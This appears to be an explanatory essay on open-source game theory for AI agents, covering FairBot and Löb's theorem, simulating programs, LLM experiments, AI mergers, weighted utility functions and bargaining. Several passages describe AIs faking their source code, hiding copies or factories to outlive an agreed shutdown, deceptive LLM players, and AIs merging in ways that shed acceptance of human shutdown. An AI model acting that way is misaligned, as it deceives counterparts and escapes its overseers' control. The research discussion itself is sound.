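When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they nevertheless cooperate. It covers formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a short version of the argument:

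1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. The formal system can verify step 2 by examining the two programs, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different formal systems. A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the FairBot's formal system proves only true statements.

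FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues addressed this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, which gives it a higher payoff. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one thinks such cooperators should be treated.

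The same logic can also produce mutual defection. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies program games, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that one could swap the two actions in FairBot. The resulting program would defect if it could prove that the other program defects, and otherwise cooperate. By the same theorem, two such programs would defect against each other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) modelled institutions that can read each other's rules, such as companies with access to each other's bylaws. They found that some designs that seem bound to defect against each other cooperate, and vice versa. Transparency can therefore make things worse for designers who choose a reasonable-looking rule without working out its consequences.

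FairBot's search has no time limit, but no real program can search forever. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Two programs with limited searches still cooperate if each considers long enough proofs, even if their limits differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), puts the theory of such programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. It also settles how two of Critch's simple programs behave when they meet. This had been an open problem, so simple programs can be hard to predict even for specialists who have the complete code.

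### Programs that simulate each other

Proofs are of little use when the other program is too complicated to prove anything about, as a large neural network may be. A program could run its opponent instead and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever stops.

Oesterheld's solution gives the program a small chance ε of cooperating without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates because of the ε chance. Each program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

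With the payoffs here, a player who always defects against this program gets 5 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, or 2 + 3ε on average. That is less than the 3 from cooperating if ε is below 1/3. A smaller ε reduces the gain from cheating but takes more computation, because the average number of nested runs is about 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, a constant defector averages 2.03, but two honest programs need about 100 runs to reach agreement. Filan thought this wasteful. Oesterheld suggested that the programs could analyse each other first and skip most of the repetition.

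A simulating program can also cooperate with some programs that look for proofs. Suppose a program looks for a proof that the simulator will cooperate if the program does. It can find one, because the simulator copies the move its simulation predicts. So two programmers could choose quite different methods and their programs could still cooperate, which CliqueBot rules out.

The method breaks down with three or more players. Each program then has to simulate at least two others, each of which simulates at least two more, and for small ε the number of simulations grows without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many earlier rounds each program simulates, and every nested simulation gets a shorter sequence, so the process ends.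 With shared random numbers, simulating programs can enforce any outcome that each player strictly prefers to the worst punishment the others could inflict. Cooper and colleagues proved that without them, simulating programs can't enforce some of the deals in Tennenholtz's theorem. Sharing random numbers requires a source that all the players trust, and this source takes on a small part of the third-party enforcer's role.

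### Partial access and tests with language models

Agents don't always need to understand each other completely. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with adjustable numbers. A player's chance of cooperating depends on its own number plus γ times the other player's number. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number to increase its own payoff.

For the payoffs used here, their formula gives a threshold of γ = 2/3. A player that becomes slightly more cooperative loses 2 for each unit of cooperation it adds, but it also gets γ units of cooperation from the other player, worth 3 each. Near the starting point, where both players are equally likely to cooperate or defect, purely selfish learning therefore moves toward cooperation when 3γ is greater than 2. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn the strength of this link, networks that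 started with no link did not reliably learn one. The model also assumes full access to the other player's numbers.

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread.

Language models are a practical way to read programs that are too messy for proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It still got 84% right when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code. The models did worse on strategies that involve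 chance.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy could see its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. Some copies were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive players took moderate advantage of the cooperative ones but did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulation of long-run competition in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximisers displaced both.

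The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round. In later rounds they did so much less, and their authors relied more on how earlier rounds had gone. The later cooperation therefore came partly from ordinary repeated dealing. An error rate of 12% also matters more when a single misreading can be disastrous than over many low-stakes rounds.

Many AI systems have no readable program that sets out their strategy. In a neural network, the strategy is spread over millions of numbers that another agent can't easily interpret. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) address this by having agents act through ordinary code, which language models write and read. They tested the method on tasks in which the players mostly needed to coordinate, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work for agents with a strong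 reason to cheat.

### Fake source code

All these results assume that the program a player shows is the one that will act. Researchers can guarantee this in an experiment because they run the programs themselves. Elsewhere, an agent could show FairBot a cooperative program, run a different one, and collect the full 5. The commenter who warned of fake code in the 2017 discussion expected the problem to get worse as agents became more advanced.

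A sceptic in a later forum discussion compared AI systems that read each other's source code to humans who try to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans, and said neither would get far without a much better understanding of what they were looking at. The systems could instead copy each other and test the copies in a sealed environment, but the sceptic expected them to find that difficult for the same reasons humans do.

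Copying also limits what the other side can learn by inspecting a single machine. An agent may show its true code on that machine while a different version runs elsewhere, so the other side has to verify both the agent's code and what else the agent controls.

### Dai's argument for merging

One reason for agents to build a new agent together is that existing agents are hard to check. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to keep paying to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have more trouble with managers and employees who pursue their own interests. Economists call these agency costs, and they help explain why companies don't all merge.

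Dai thought that two AI systems could merge by building a third, designed to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transferring all their information and assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests, so nobody would need to supervise it. The original AIs would only have to verify, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed goal. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running.

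Whether agents should merge or keep trading depends heavily on how long they expect to deal with each other. Suppose that bargaining and enforcement cost them c each year, and that they value each year at 95% of the one before. The total cost of trading is then c/(1 − 0.95), or 20c, so they should merge if designing and checking the successor costs less than that. If they value all future years equally and expect to last indefinitely, the total cost of trading eventually exceeds any finite cost of merging.

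Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Minds that could not merge but could modify themselves might agree to adopt a common utility function, with a trusted third party to verify the changes. This process could stop before all the minds shared one utility function, because if they had all joined one of two groups, no third party would be left to oversee a deal between the groups.

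Dai regarded intelligence as more than the pursuit of a fixed goal. An intelligent agent may, for example, want to answer philosophical questions before it decides what to pursue. The argument applies to the goals that remain once the agent has dealt with such matters.

A single check is enough only if the successor keeps the goal that its builders gave it. In the 2017 discussion, one commenter pointed out that human parents have at best a hazy idea of what their children will want. The commenter argued that a new agent becomes separate from its maker as soon as it modifies itself or has experiences that its maker did not observe. In response to worries about fake code, another commenter said that an agent could create its successor inside a simulated environment and inspect it in detail. This would let the builders examine the successor much more closely than they could a stranger, but it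 doesn't guarantee that they will understand what they see, especially if they want a successor more capable than themselves.

### A merger in four steps

cousin_it proposed a procedure for merging in the same 2017 discussion:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
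4. Both originals shut down, and the joint AI pursues their combined goals.

cousin_it thought the AIs would not have to prove that they were rational or honest, because they could design the process so that any deviation helped the other side. The gradual transfer shows how this might work. If each AI hands over 1% of its resources at a time and waits for the other to do the same, one that stops partway is ahead by a single instalment at most. The joint AI also grows stronger with every instalment, and it serves both sides.

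The other participant in the exchange objected to the last step: if the originals have to shut down at the same moment, each can gain by staying on while the other shuts down. This commenter had worked in business and found that almost every deal involved some cheating, in a new form each time.

How much the survivor gains depends on what it still has. An AI that has handed over everything can do little against a successor that controls the resources of both. One with a hidden factory or weapon could be dangerous, and a hidden copy could survive the shutdown even if the original kept its promise. The parties therefore have to verify that nothing remains outside the merger, and showing that something doesn't exist is much harder than inspecting an object both sides can see. This is probably the check in Dai's scheme most likely to make merging use a lot of resources.

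### Goals that are hard to separate

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that powerful robots would keep the peace with the same laws that protected human property, so that humans could live comfortably, much like retirees. Dai concluded that if AIs could merge, work to preserve today's legal institutions for that purpose would probably be futile.

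The other conclusion was that if coordination is a competitive advantage, an AI safety method that makes it harder for an AI to coordinate also makes that AI less competitive. Dai's example was an AI that allows humans to shut it down or change how it works. It seemingly could not merge with an AI that doesn't allow this, because their successor would have to both accept and not accept human control.

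A critic objected that advanced AIs might not have explicit utility functions to combine. Their goals could be inside a neural network, in a form that nobody could easily write down. Dai answered that the AIs could combine their goals without writing them down, by isolating the parts of each network that encode its goals and building a successor to maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. To agree on the weights, they would probably have to look inside those parts as well.

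This still requires that the goals be separable from everything else in the network. Dai asked why there would not be other AIs, nearly as intelligent but with cleanly separable goals, that could merge and outcompete the rest. This is plausible if merging brings a large advantage and making goals separable reduces ability only slightly, but Dai offered no evidence about the size of either effect. Even if Dai is right that merged AIs would eventually win, the first powerful AIs might not be able to merge.

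In the later forum discussion, a commenter suggested that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate over a successor and build it together, with values that were a compromise between their own. AIs with simple goals would find this easiest because they would have less to explain and verify.

### Free-riding among many parties

A deal among many parties can fail even if each of them would gain enormously from it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a future society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy for simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or for something everybody values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values the private use 1,000 times as much as the shared one.

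Without a deal, the million people are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they all give their galaxies to the shared good, each person gets a million times 1/1,000, or 1,000. But a person who keeps their galaxy for simulations while the other 999,999 people contribute gets 999.999 from the shared good plus 1 from the simulations, or 1,000.999. Keeping the galaxy is better by 0.999 whatever the others do, so everyone chooses simulations and gets a value of 1.

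The methods that work for two parties do not extend easily to a group of a million. If everyone threatened to stop contributing when one person cheated, each would have to give up a value of about 999 to punish a loss of 0.001, and nobody would believe the threat. The group could instead sign a contract that takes effect only if all million people join. Every signature would be decisive, but anyone could block the deal or demand a special payment for joining. If the contract needed only 990,000 signatures, people would try to be among the 10,000 who stayed out.

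Forethought initially hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts practical, because deals and commitments would be easier to make. It concluded that free-riding would still be surprisingly hard to avoid. Technology could also create new ways to free-ride, such as people altering their own values so that they no longer care about a shared good and then refusing to pay for it.

Governments solve the problem today by taxing everyone. Taxation also takes money from people who don't want the good, and it requires an enforcer with power over all the parties. Forethought therefore favours a wide distribution of power together with a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. This recommendation depends partly on people valuing each additional galaxy as much as the last. Someone who always spent a fixed share of income on shared goods would not spend more when a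 deal made them cheaper.

Dai's prediction that a whole society of AIs would merge runs into the same difficulty if those AIs have some goals in common. An AI that stays out can use its own resources for its private goals and still benefit from the merged agent's work on the shared ones. The merged agent can ignore the outsider's private goals, but it can't exclude the outsider from the benefits of that shared work.

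## What a shared utility function is and how its weights are set

Before two agents can merge, they have to agree on what their successor will pursue. Wei Dai and cousin_it both assumed that it would maximise a weighted sum of the original utility functions:

w·U1 + (1 − w)·U2,

where U1 and U2 are the two agents' utility functions and w is a number between 0 and 1. This form is less arbitrary than it looks. If the agents have the same beliefs and want a Pareto optimal policy, they will act as if they were maximising such a sum, even if neither of them ever writes one down. But the argument for this leaves w open, and w is what the agents have most reason to fight over.

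### Why a weighted sum

Each policy open to the successor is a point on a graph, with the first agent's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second agent's on the vertical axis. *Complete Class*, a forum essay on the foundations of decision theory, uses an example with options worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither (1, 10) nor (10, 1) is better than (2, 2) for both agents, but a coin toss between them is, because it gives each agent an expected utility of 5.5. A successor that can choose at random can reach every point on the straight line between any two of its options, so the set of reachable points is convex.

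The Pareto optimal policies lie along the upper right edge of this region, the Pareto frontier. Because the region has no dents, a straight line can touch the frontier at any chosen point while the whole region stays on one side of it. The slope of the line is an exchange rate between the two utilities, which gives a pair of weights. With those weights, no point in the region has a higher weighted sum than the point where the line touches. Critch (2017) proves the result this way in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. Conversely, if both weights are above zero, a policy that maximises the weighted sum must be Pareto optimal, since any gain for one agent at no loss to the other would raise the sum.

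The exchange rate has to stay the same across everything the successor does. Suppose it faces two choices. In the first, it can give the first agent 2 units of utility or the second agent 3. In the second, it can give the first agent 3 or the second agent 2. If it favours the first agent in the first choice and the second agent in the second, each gets 2. If it does the reverse, each gets 3. Agents who bargain over one decision at a time can easily end up with the worse result, which is a reason to settle the whole policy at once.

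The agents may pick a point on the frontier by a method that doesn't start from weights, such as a fairness rule, and only then work out which weights fit that point. If their options changed, the same method might pick a point with different weights.

Economists know the weighted sum from another argument. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how a society should rank risky prospects if it respects its members' preferences. As Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set it out, his theorem has three conditions:

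- Every member ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility.
- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group is indifferent between two lotteries if all its members are, and it prefers one lottery if some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with positive weights, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Each lottery's description includes its probabilities, so everyone agrees on them.

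Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain why a shared utility function adds the value of pleasing each person. Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their favourite or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides which of them gets their favourite while the other gets a coconut. Each has an even chance of their favourite in either lottery, so both are indifferent between the lotteries, and the group must be too. If two coconuts are worth zero to the group, the first lottery is worth half the value of pleasing both. The second is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. The value of pleasing both must therefore equal the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

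The condition that the group itself ranks lotteries by expected utility can be disputed. Under this condition, a group that is equally happy to give an indivisible prize to Ann or to Bob can't prefer to toss a coin for it, although many people would think the coin toss fairer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics reject the axiom behind this result, which requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options never changes which is better.

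Harsanyi took his theorem as support for utilitarianism. Economists have long disputed this because the utility numbers come from choices under risk and may not measure anyone's welfare. Two agents negotiating a merger don't need to settle that dispute, since they only need numbers that determine which deals each would accept. But they are affected by another of Mongin and Pivato's points, that doubling every number in one agent's utility function and halving its weight doesn't change the successor's behaviour. A "60–40 weighting" therefore has no meaning until the agents have fixed the scales on which they measure the two utilities.

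### Paperclips and thumbtacks

Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) gives the best-known example of such a merger. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. War would waste resources, might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and might tempt the loser to destroy everything. Alexander suggests that both AIs could instead rewrite themselves into a successor they had agreed on beforehand, which wants paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". He calls this a values handshake, and uses it as a step towards a pact among all superintelligences.

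The AIs could instead divide the universe between them. Alexander thought the handshake was better, partly because some resources may suit one product more than the other. Suppose there are 100 stars, 50 rich in iron and 50 rich in brass. Each iron-rich star can yield 3 units of paperclips or 1 unit of thumbtacks, and each brass-rich star can yield 1 unit of paperclips or 3 units of thumbtacks. Suppose also that each AI's utility is the amount of its own product.

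| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War that destroys nothing, on average | 120 | 80 |
| 60–40 split of both kinds of star | 120 | 80 |
| The same split, followed by a one-for-one swap of 20 stars | 160 | 120 |
| Successor with a weight of 0.6 on paperclips | 150 | 150 |

The successor makes paperclips from all the iron and thumbtacks from all the brass, so both AIs do much better than they would with a simple split. But they can also improve on a simple split by trading stars afterwards. After the split, the thumbtack AI has 20 iron-rich stars that are worth more to the paperclip AI, which has 30 brass-rich stars that are worth more to the thumbtack AI. Swapping 20 of each takes them to the Pareto frontier, as merging does. The gain comes from specialisation, and merging is one way to get it without arranging and enforcing each trade. The other advantage Alexander gives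 for merging, that a merged AI would present a united front to any third party, does not depend on the stars.

### When a 60–40 weight makes only paperclips

In this example, a weight of 0.6 on paperclips leads to equal amounts of the two products. The successor compares the weighted value of each star's possible products. An iron-rich star is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 as paperclips and 0.4 as a thumbtack, so the successor makes paperclips from it. A brass-rich star is worth 0.6 as a paperclip and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 as thumbtacks, so the successor makes thumbtacks. Any weight on paperclips between 1/4 and 3/4 gives the same result.

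Now suppose that all 100 stars are alike, and each can yield either 1 paperclip or 1 thumbtack. With a weight of 0.6 on paperclips, every star is worth 0.6 as a paperclip and 0.4 as a thumbtack, so the successor makes 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI would expect 40 thumbtacks from a harmless war, so it would not agree to this. Lowering the weight below 0.5 doesn't help, because the successor would then make only thumbtacks. At exactly 0.5, the successor doesn't care what it makes. It might produce 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, but if thumbtacks became even slightly easier to make, it would make only thumbtacks.

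The problem arises when utilities are linear in output, so that the hundredth paperclip is worth as much as the first. If each AI's utility were the square root of its output, a weight of 0.6 would produce about 69 paperclips and 31 thumbtacks. If it were the logarithm, the mix would be 60–40. Alexander's description of the successor is therefore right for some utility functions but badly wrong for others, including the linear one that people usually attribute to a paperclip maximiser.

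When the stars are identical and utilities are linear, the Pareto frontier on the graph is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). A line of equal weighted utility touches the frontier only at one end unless the two have the same slope, in which case they coincide and the weights don't determine which point the successor should choose. On a curved frontier, each point has its own slope, so one pair of weights is enough to pick out a point.

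cousin_it's repair was to have the two AIs bargain over a probability distribution over weights. They then draw one pair of weights from it, and the successor keeps that pair. With identical stars, they could agree on a 60% chance that the successor cares only about paperclips and a 40% chance that it cares only about thumbtacks. The average output is 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. AIs with linear utilities value this lottery exactly as much as a certain 60–40 mix, and it gives each the same odds as the war without the damage.

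The lottery should only mix outcomes on the same flat stretch of the frontier. With the iron and brass stars, a 60–40 lottery between all paperclips and all thumbtacks would give an average of 120 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks, which is worse for both AIs than the 150 of each that they can make by specialising. To average the 160 paperclips and 120 thumbtacks that they got by splitting and trading, they could draw a weight of 0.8 with probability 0.2 and a weight of 0.6 otherwise. With the first weight they make 200 paperclips and no thumbtacks, and with the second they make 150 of each.

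Once an AI knows that it has lost the draw, it has an incentive to back out, like the country that loses Dai's roll of a ten-sided die. The two AIs can avoid this by handing over their resources before the draw. They also have to make the draw part of the successor's construction rather than leave it to the successor's judgement, because an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to all of the lottery's outcomes.

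Critch suggested fixing this differently, by changing the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. A single pair of weights would then be enough to pick out any point on it, though each AI would lose a tiny amount by its original standards. The successor could also make some of both products, but it would be pursuing something that neither AI quite wanted.

### Agents with different beliefs

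So far the two agents have agreed on all probabilities. If they don't, Harsanyi's theorem becomes an impossibility result. Mongin and Pivato describe a version for agents whose choices reveal their subjective probabilities. If two such agents differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, but agree on how to rank at least one pair of prospects, no group ranking based on expected utility can respect all the preferences they share.

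Critch's example shows how this happens. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this deal, so both prefer it to the 20 they would get from half a cake. But a robot that gives their utilities equal weight and has its own single probability for red would reject the deal. Whatever that probability is, exactly one of them will get a whole cake, so the robot values the deal at 15 and sharing at 20.

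Critch proved that a Pareto optimal policy must judge each agent's prospects by that agent's own beliefs and, after each observation, shift the weights towards whoever thought the observation more likely. To get the new weights, the successor multiplies each agent's weight by the probability that agent gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but here it changes how much each agent's preferences count.

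Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The paperclip AI thinks each newly explored galaxy has an 80% chance of being rich in iron, and the thumbtack AI thinks 40%. The first galaxy is rich in iron and the second is not.

| Observation | Paperclip AI | Thumbtack AI | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First galaxy has iron | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
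| Second galaxy has none | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Each AI expects to gain from this. The paperclip AI expects its weight after the first galaxy to average about 0.67, up from 0.6, and the thumbtack AI expects its own to average 0.5, up from 0.4. They can't both be right, but each has a reason to sign, just as people on opposite sides of a bet do.

The agents are betting their influence over the future. *Complete Class* compares this with futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that citizens vote on values and bet on beliefs. People who bet badly in Hanson's scheme lose money but keep their vote, whereas in Critch's they lose voting weight, and an agent that gave zero probability to something that then happens loses all its weight for good. *Complete Class* calls this "perhaps, rather harsh" as a system of government, but points out that standard rational agents would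 gladly accept it.

Critch also assumed that the agents know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from the disagreement. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should treat his opinion as information. She might give up some of her weight in return for what he knows.

The AIs can keep the weights fixed by treating their disagreement as a difference in values, as cousin_it suggested for agents that disagree about who would win a war. In the cake example, Alice and Bob could both adopt a 50% probability for red. Alice would then multiply her utilities by 1.8 in the red case and by 0.2 in the green case, and Bob would do the opposite. If the cake looks red and the weights are equal, giving it all to Alice is worth 1.8 × 30 = 54, sharing it is worth 36 + 4 = 40, and giving it all to Bob is worth 6. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and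 Bob the whole cake if it looks green, exactly as under Critch's policy.

Critch's changing weights and Harsanyi's fixed ones can thus describe the same behaviour. Dai suspected that updateless agents would not need Critch's correction, since they choose their whole policy before observing anything, but had not examined the matter closely. The two descriptions are not equivalent if one AI gives zero probability to an event the other thinks possible. In that case, cousin_it would let the AI that thinks the event possible decide what to do if it happens.

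Beliefs and preferences are not interchangeable for every purpose. An agent that is wrong about iron would normally want to find out. But if the merger records its error as a special concern for iron-rich galaxies, the successor will keep acting on it.

### What decides the weights

Pareto optimality rules out very little. As Critch notes, ignoring one party completely is Pareto optimal. Even if the agents consider only deals within the bargaining range, they still have to choose one.

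Suppose the two AIs face 100 identical stars again, and a war would destroy 20 of them. On average, war leaves the paperclip AI with 60% of the remaining 80 stars, or 48, and the thumbtack AI with 32. A deal would save those 20 stars, so the paperclip AI could end up with anything from 48 to 68. Alexander's rule, which divides the stars by each side's odds of winning the war, gives it 60.

The mathematician John Nash proposed another rule in 1950. The parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. Here each AI gains 10 stars, so the paperclip AI gets 58 and the thumbtack AI gets 42. The Nash solution doesn't depend on how each party scales its utility, which is a considerable advantage for agents with no common unit.

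The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also has a good claim to fairness. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could hope for. With the identical stars, it gives 58 and 42, as Nash's rule does. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that the two rules always agree when the parties can pay each other freely enough to make the frontier completely flat, and that both then split the surplus equally. Elsewhere they can disagree. With the iron and brass stars, and a harmless war as the alternative, Nash's rule gives 150 of each product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives about 156 paperclips and 133 thumbtacks, so each AI would have a reason to insist on a different rule.

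All these rules start from what happens if the talks fail, so, like the X/2 rule, they reward an AI for making war more destructive. Suppose the thumbtack AI builds a device that would burn 25 more stars in a war. War would then leave 55 stars, worth 33 to the paperclip AI and 22 to the thumbtack AI. A deal would now save 45 stars, and Nash's rule would give the thumbtack AI 44.5 of the 100 instead of 42, even though the device makes no thumbtacks. As war becomes more destructive, Nash's division approaches 50–50 whatever the odds of winning.

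cousin_it thought that the hardest part of bargaining was to say how it differs from extortion, and reported that people on the forum had tried and failed many times. One might ask what the thumbtack AI would do if nobody could respond to its threats. It would still fight for stars, because it wants them, but it would have no reason to burn any. By this test, the paperclip AI should take the ordinary risk of war into account and ignore the device. The test is harder to apply to a weapon that helps to win stars and also happens to destroy them. And if the thumbtack AI has bound itself to use the device, ignoring it could be very expensive.

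### Races to commit first

An agent can gain a lot by committing to a demand before the other does. In the example where war destroys 20 stars, suppose the paperclip AI irrevocably commits to fighting unless it gets 67. The thumbtack AI can then accept 33 or fight for an average of 32, so it accepts 33. If the thumbtack AI commits first, it can demand 51 and leave the paperclip AI with 49, which is more than the 48 it expects from war. Each AI gets 18 more stars by committing first than it would if the other did. If both commit before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 118 stars, more than the 100 available, and they fight.

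Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that consequentialists, meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences, are especially prone to this. Such an agent doesn't care whether its options result from someone else's earlier bad behaviour. It accepts the 33 stars because 33 is more than 32, and anyone who can predict this has a reason to commit before it does. The agent therefore has a reason to commit as soon as possible, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand. Kokotajlo first presented these as strong claims "weakly held", and a year later called the problem one of the most important to think about.

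More intelligence doesn't obviously help. An agent that is good at predicting others may foresee that its rival will commit to an aggressive demand, and then find that its best response is to give in. It might have done better without the prediction. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first proposed a solution in which a superintelligent AI resists such pressure by not simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, leaving the more modest hope that if two commitments clash only slightly, the parties can keep the clash from growing into a disaster.

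### How to answer an unfair offer

An agent that accepts any offer better than war will get offers barely better than war, but if it rejects every offer it considers unfair, it will end up fighting agents that honestly disagree with it about fairness. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a policy in between, which is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one.

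He used four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier. Each player gets 12 if both cooperate throughout and 8 if both defect throughout. Suppose one player thinks (12, 12) is fair, and the other thinks (11, 13) is. If the first player accepted (11, 13), others would learn to claim that fairness favours them. But it can safely accept (10, 11), because the other player then gets less than the 12 it would have got under the first player's fair division, and so gains nothing from its unusual idea of fairness. Both players still get more than 8.

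With a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the responder can apply the same principle by randomizing whether to accept an unfair offer. Suppose the two sides have 10 to divide, both get nothing if they fail to agree, and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. The proposer offers 4 and keeps 6. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer gets 6p on average, so the responder keeps this below 5 by setting p just under 5/6, or about 83%. If the offer is 3, the proposer keeps 7, and p has to be just under 5/7, or about 71%. In general, p should be slightly less than the proposer's fair share divided by what the proposer demands.

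The proposer can't gain by making an unfair offer, and the responder gets 3.3 on average when the offer is 4, instead of nothing. But the policy deters unfair offers only if the proposer knows about it beforehand. Once the proposer has offered 4, the responder gives up 4 by refusing, so an agent that considers only the consequences from then on would always accept. The responder therefore has to be updateless or have a way to bind itself to the policy.

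The two AIs could end up in this position even if both acted in good faith. By Nash's rule, each should gain 10 of the 20 stars that peace saves. Alexander's 60–40 division splits those 20 stars in the same ratio, so the paperclip AI gains 12 and the thumbtack AI gains 8. A thumbtack AI that believed in Nash's rule would accept this division with a probability just under 5/6. Otherwise, the two would go to war over a difference of two stars. The risk grows quickly with the disagreement. If each side of the original bargain thinks it deserves 9 out of 10, the responder accepts an offer of 1 with a probability below 1/9.

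Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule in the replies, under which each player gets the amount the other thinks it deserves. In Yudkowsky's example, the second player thinks the first deserves 11, and the first thinks the second deserves 12, so they get (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). Neither player can gain by exaggerating its own fair share, because its claims affect only what the other gets.

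This is also the rule's weakness, because a player loses nothing by declaring that the other deserves very little. A slightly spiteful player would do so, and a calculating one could use the possibility as a threat. Under Yudkowsky's rule, such a claim also reduces the player's own payoff. One commenter described this penalty as "training wheels" and expected that agents able to fully inspect each other's decision procedures would reduce it almost to zero, bringing them close to Armstrong's rule.

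Both rules require each agent to have an idea of fairness before bargaining starts. Yudkowsky assumed one, calling it "magical", because utilities have no common scale for comparing two agents' shares. An agent may also lie about its preferences or about how well it would do without a deal. Critch lists this among the unsolved problems for his framework, where Alice can get a larger weight by convincing Bob that she needs an agreement less than she really does.

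## Changing one's own goals to win trust

Instead of building a joint successor, an agent could change its own goal to the shared utility function, as the AIs do in Alexander's values handshake. It is not obvious why an agent would want to do this, since it judges every option, including a change of goal, by the goal it has now. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to thumbtacks would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has.

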